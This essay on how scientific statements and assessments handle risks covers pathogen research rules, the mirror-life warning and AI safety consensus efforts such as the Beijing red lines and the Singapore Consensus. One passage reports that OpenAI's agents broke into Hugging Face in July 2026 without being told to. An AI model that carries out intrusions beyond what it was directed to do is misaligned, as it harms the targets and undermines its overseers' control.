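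Marc Lipsitch signed the Cambridge statement and has long wanted stricter rules, yet he thinks the new ones could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists for Science had proposed the society as a "neutral party" in 2014, although it was unlikely to be neutral because it represents microbiologists.

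The statements drew attention to the choice, and the assessment then narrowed the options. Politicians had to decide how much risk to accept, and by the time they did, there had been a real pandemic, whose origin people still dispute.

### Mirror life: a warning with its evidence attached

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the fear is that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, would fail to recognise or attack it.

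In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a short article on this danger in the journal *Science*. Many of them also wrote the accompanying technical report, which is 299 pages long according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. *Biological risk from the mirror world* summarises the article's advice that nobody should create mirror bacteria, however secure the laboratory, and that funders should not pay for attempts.

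Publishing the short article and the detailed assessment together avoided a weakness of the 2014 statements, whose readers waited about 17 months for an assessment. A journalist could explain the article in a paragraph, and an immunologist who doubted it could look up the argument about immune evasion in the assessment and dispute a particular step.

The list of authors was also unusually informative because some of them had been working towards mirror life and were giving up their own goal. A team wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as its members knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus reported that there was still no known group trying, although the EU, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Neither 2014 statement produced a voluntary change like this, but this one was much easier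 to obtain because the field was tiny, no product depended on mirror bacteria, and researchers could go on making mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Other bodies then took up the warning. At a conference in February 2025, nearly 100 experts, by ECOticias' count, signed a plea that nobody create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks (quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief quoted by the UN's university (UNU), called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

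Like the 2025 superintelligence statement, the entreaty calls for a prohibition that scientific evidence could lift. Dean Ball's objection that people must build the dangerous thing to learn whether it is safe applies less to the entreaty, because researchers can expose animals or laboratory-grown tissue to single mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and observe the immune response. Such tests could strengthen or weaken the case for the prohibition without anyone making a mirror organism, though they would reveal less about how one would behave in soil or the sea.

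### What remains unsettled about mirror life

Largely the same people wrote the warning and the technical report supporting it, so the report was not an independent assessment. The closest to an outside check so far is a two-day workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Eleven of the article's authors sit on the advisory committee of the fund that requested the workshop. That connection is public, and sceptics still took part. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views varied on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The proceedings record points made by individuals, with a note that they are not a consensus.

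Participants also discussed where research should stop before the final step. Several thought a clear stopping point was necessary, and the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be one. A ribosome makes a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make the other parts in bulk. Others noted that getting from a ribosome to a living cell might still involve large technical hurdles. Stopping at the ribosome would leave a wide margin of safety but might prevent useful drug research.

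Ten months later, the US government added mirror life to its policy on dangerous research. A six-word footnote includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the work the government will not fund. The footnote does not mention ribosomes, and the agencies' guidance will determine whether work on them counts as "potential" dangerous research and must therefore go to the review body. The restriction covers only federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

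There is probably time for a full assessment of mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated that mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away, although members of the original group thought a decade might be enough with sufficient money and staff. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want work on laws and treaties to start now because both are slow. By the four questions above, mirror life no longer needs a statement. Governments have noticed it, experts disagree mainly about facts, and nobody has a strong interest in blocking a report. These conditions favour a full assessment, led by people who did not write the 2024 article.

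### Intermediate forms in AI

AI researchers have tried documents longer than a sentence and shorter than a full assessment. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together small groups of senior scientists, many from China and the West, for a few days at a time. Participants then sign a statement of a page or two as individuals. Because they can help shape the wording, the statement can be more specific than one that thousands of strangers must accept unchanged.

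The statement from the Beijing meeting in March 2024 is the most precise. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about any of this. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies, developers to show that their systems are safe, and funders to support independent research on verification.

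Red lines are useful only if people can tell when someone has crossed one. The line on cyberattacks concerns systems that can cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm without human direction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, but it was unclear whether they had crossed the line because the signatories had not defined how much harm is serious. A threshold in dollars would have settled this, but fewer people would probably have signed.

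The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, is closer to an assessment. It is a few dozen pages long and came out of a conference attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee wrote a draft and revised it in response to participants' comments, aiming to record points of broad agreement. Participants did not have to approve every sentence, so a participant's name on the document is weaker evidence that they believe what it says than a signature on the Beijing text.

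The participants organised research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They covered technical research but not policy. This let people from rival companies and countries take part, since most of them would benefit from a better way to test a model. A funder can use the result directly, but it is much less help to a minister deciding whether to restrict AI, because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can support the same research as someone who expects it.

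| | Dialogue statements | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A page or two | A few dozen pages |
| Rule of assent | Individual signatures | Broad agreement after rounds of comments |
| What it specifies | Red lines and requests to governments, developers and funders | Topics for technical research |
| What it leaves open | Exact thresholds and enforcement | How large the risk is and what governments should do |

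### Dividing the work between institutions

In 2024 a group from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They proposed that the UN produce a broad assessment with deep involvement from its member states, roughly on the IPCC's model, while independent scientists kept publishing a narrower yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The scientists could work quickly and report unwelcome findings, and the UN assessment would give governments a text they felt was theirs.

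Two bodies now exist, but they do not divide the work this way, because governments do not approve the wording of either body's reports. The political half of the plan has moved to the UN's Global Dialogue, where diplomats can negotiate over what to do without editing the scientific findings. This may be an improvement, but it leaves governments with no scientific text they have committed to accept.

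One objection to the proposal is that it duplicates work, since both bodies draw on a limited supply of experts and have given a lot of space to frontier AI. Another is that a government can quote whichever report suits it when the two differ. The bodies could reduce both problems by agreeing on who covers what and publishing a joint note whenever their findings conflict. Competition also has some value because each report can expose the other's mistakes, although the overlap between the two teams reduces this benefit.

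In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) identifies a different gap, arguing that no established body formed a consensus about what the evidence means for AI policy. He treats this as a separate task from producing evidence and from synthesising it. He would leave the *International AI Safety Report* as a synthesis, because its team of about a hundred already has enough to do. He considers the AI summits too political for the job. At the 2023 summit, the American vice-president said her country wanted to address the full spectrum of AI risk, and at the 2025 summit her successor said he had not come to discuss safety.

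Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a machine learning conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, to take this on, starting with cheap pilots. A working group would meet year-round. A special track would invite surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of why evidence conflicts. The conference would also hold debates on unresolved questions and survey its community before and after the event. The surveys are the best part of the plan because they would reach people who would never sign a statement or join a panel.

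He suggests starting with technical questions that hold up policy, such as which safety tests are trustworthy and how to decide which AI models a law should cover. The second question needs attention because proposals differ widely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposed treaties that would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation, and the limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Researchers at NeurIPS could establish how well computation predicts dangerous abilities, but the choice of limit also depends on how much risk people will accept, and conference attendees have no special authority on that.

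Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that policy is not NeurIPS's business. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has repeatedly widened its scope. The second is that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that opponents can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce an uncertainty. Both replies are reasonable for the narrow questions he picks, but weaker for catastrophic risk, where he concedes that experts disagree most and that seeking consensus may obscure extreme possibilities.

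The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies supply many of its attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money, and he would manage this with rules like those for reviewing papers. A reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, but this would not work for a question about regulating companies that employ a large part of the field. Publishing survey results separately for academics and company staff would at least show whether their answers differ. Expertise is the other difficulty, because Field's survey suggests that many NeurIPS authors are unfamiliar with the arguments about catastrophic risk. They are therefore better placed to judge a benchmark than how likely people are to lose control of AI.

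### Matching the form to the need

| Need | Form | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to a neglected danger | Signed statement with one claim | Readers mistake the list for a measure of expert opinion | Verified names, disclosed interests and a survey of people who did not sign |
| A decision due within weeks or months | Statement asking for a temporary measure and an assessment | The measure lapses, or becomes permanent, before the evidence arrives | An end date, and a named body to do the assessment |
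| Knowledge of how large a risk is | Independent assessment | It is out of date, or its authors share a mistake | Outside review, short updates and privately recorded estimates |
| A shared text for negotiations | Summary approved line by line | Deletions, vague wording or deadlock | Publish the full report regardless, and name objecting governments in footnotes |
| Experts who disagree about facts | Assessment that sets out each position | A tiny minority looks like half the field | State how many authors hold each position |
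| Experts who disagree about values | Rival statements and a shared account of the facts | Each side presents its values as science | Signatories say what evidence would change their minds |
| Warning of a new danger in a small field | Short article with a technical report | The same people make the claim and check it | A later assessment led by people outside the original group |
| Cooperation between rival countries or companies | Statement from a small meeting, or a joint research agenda | Key terms stay undefined | Attach a test or a number to each commitment |
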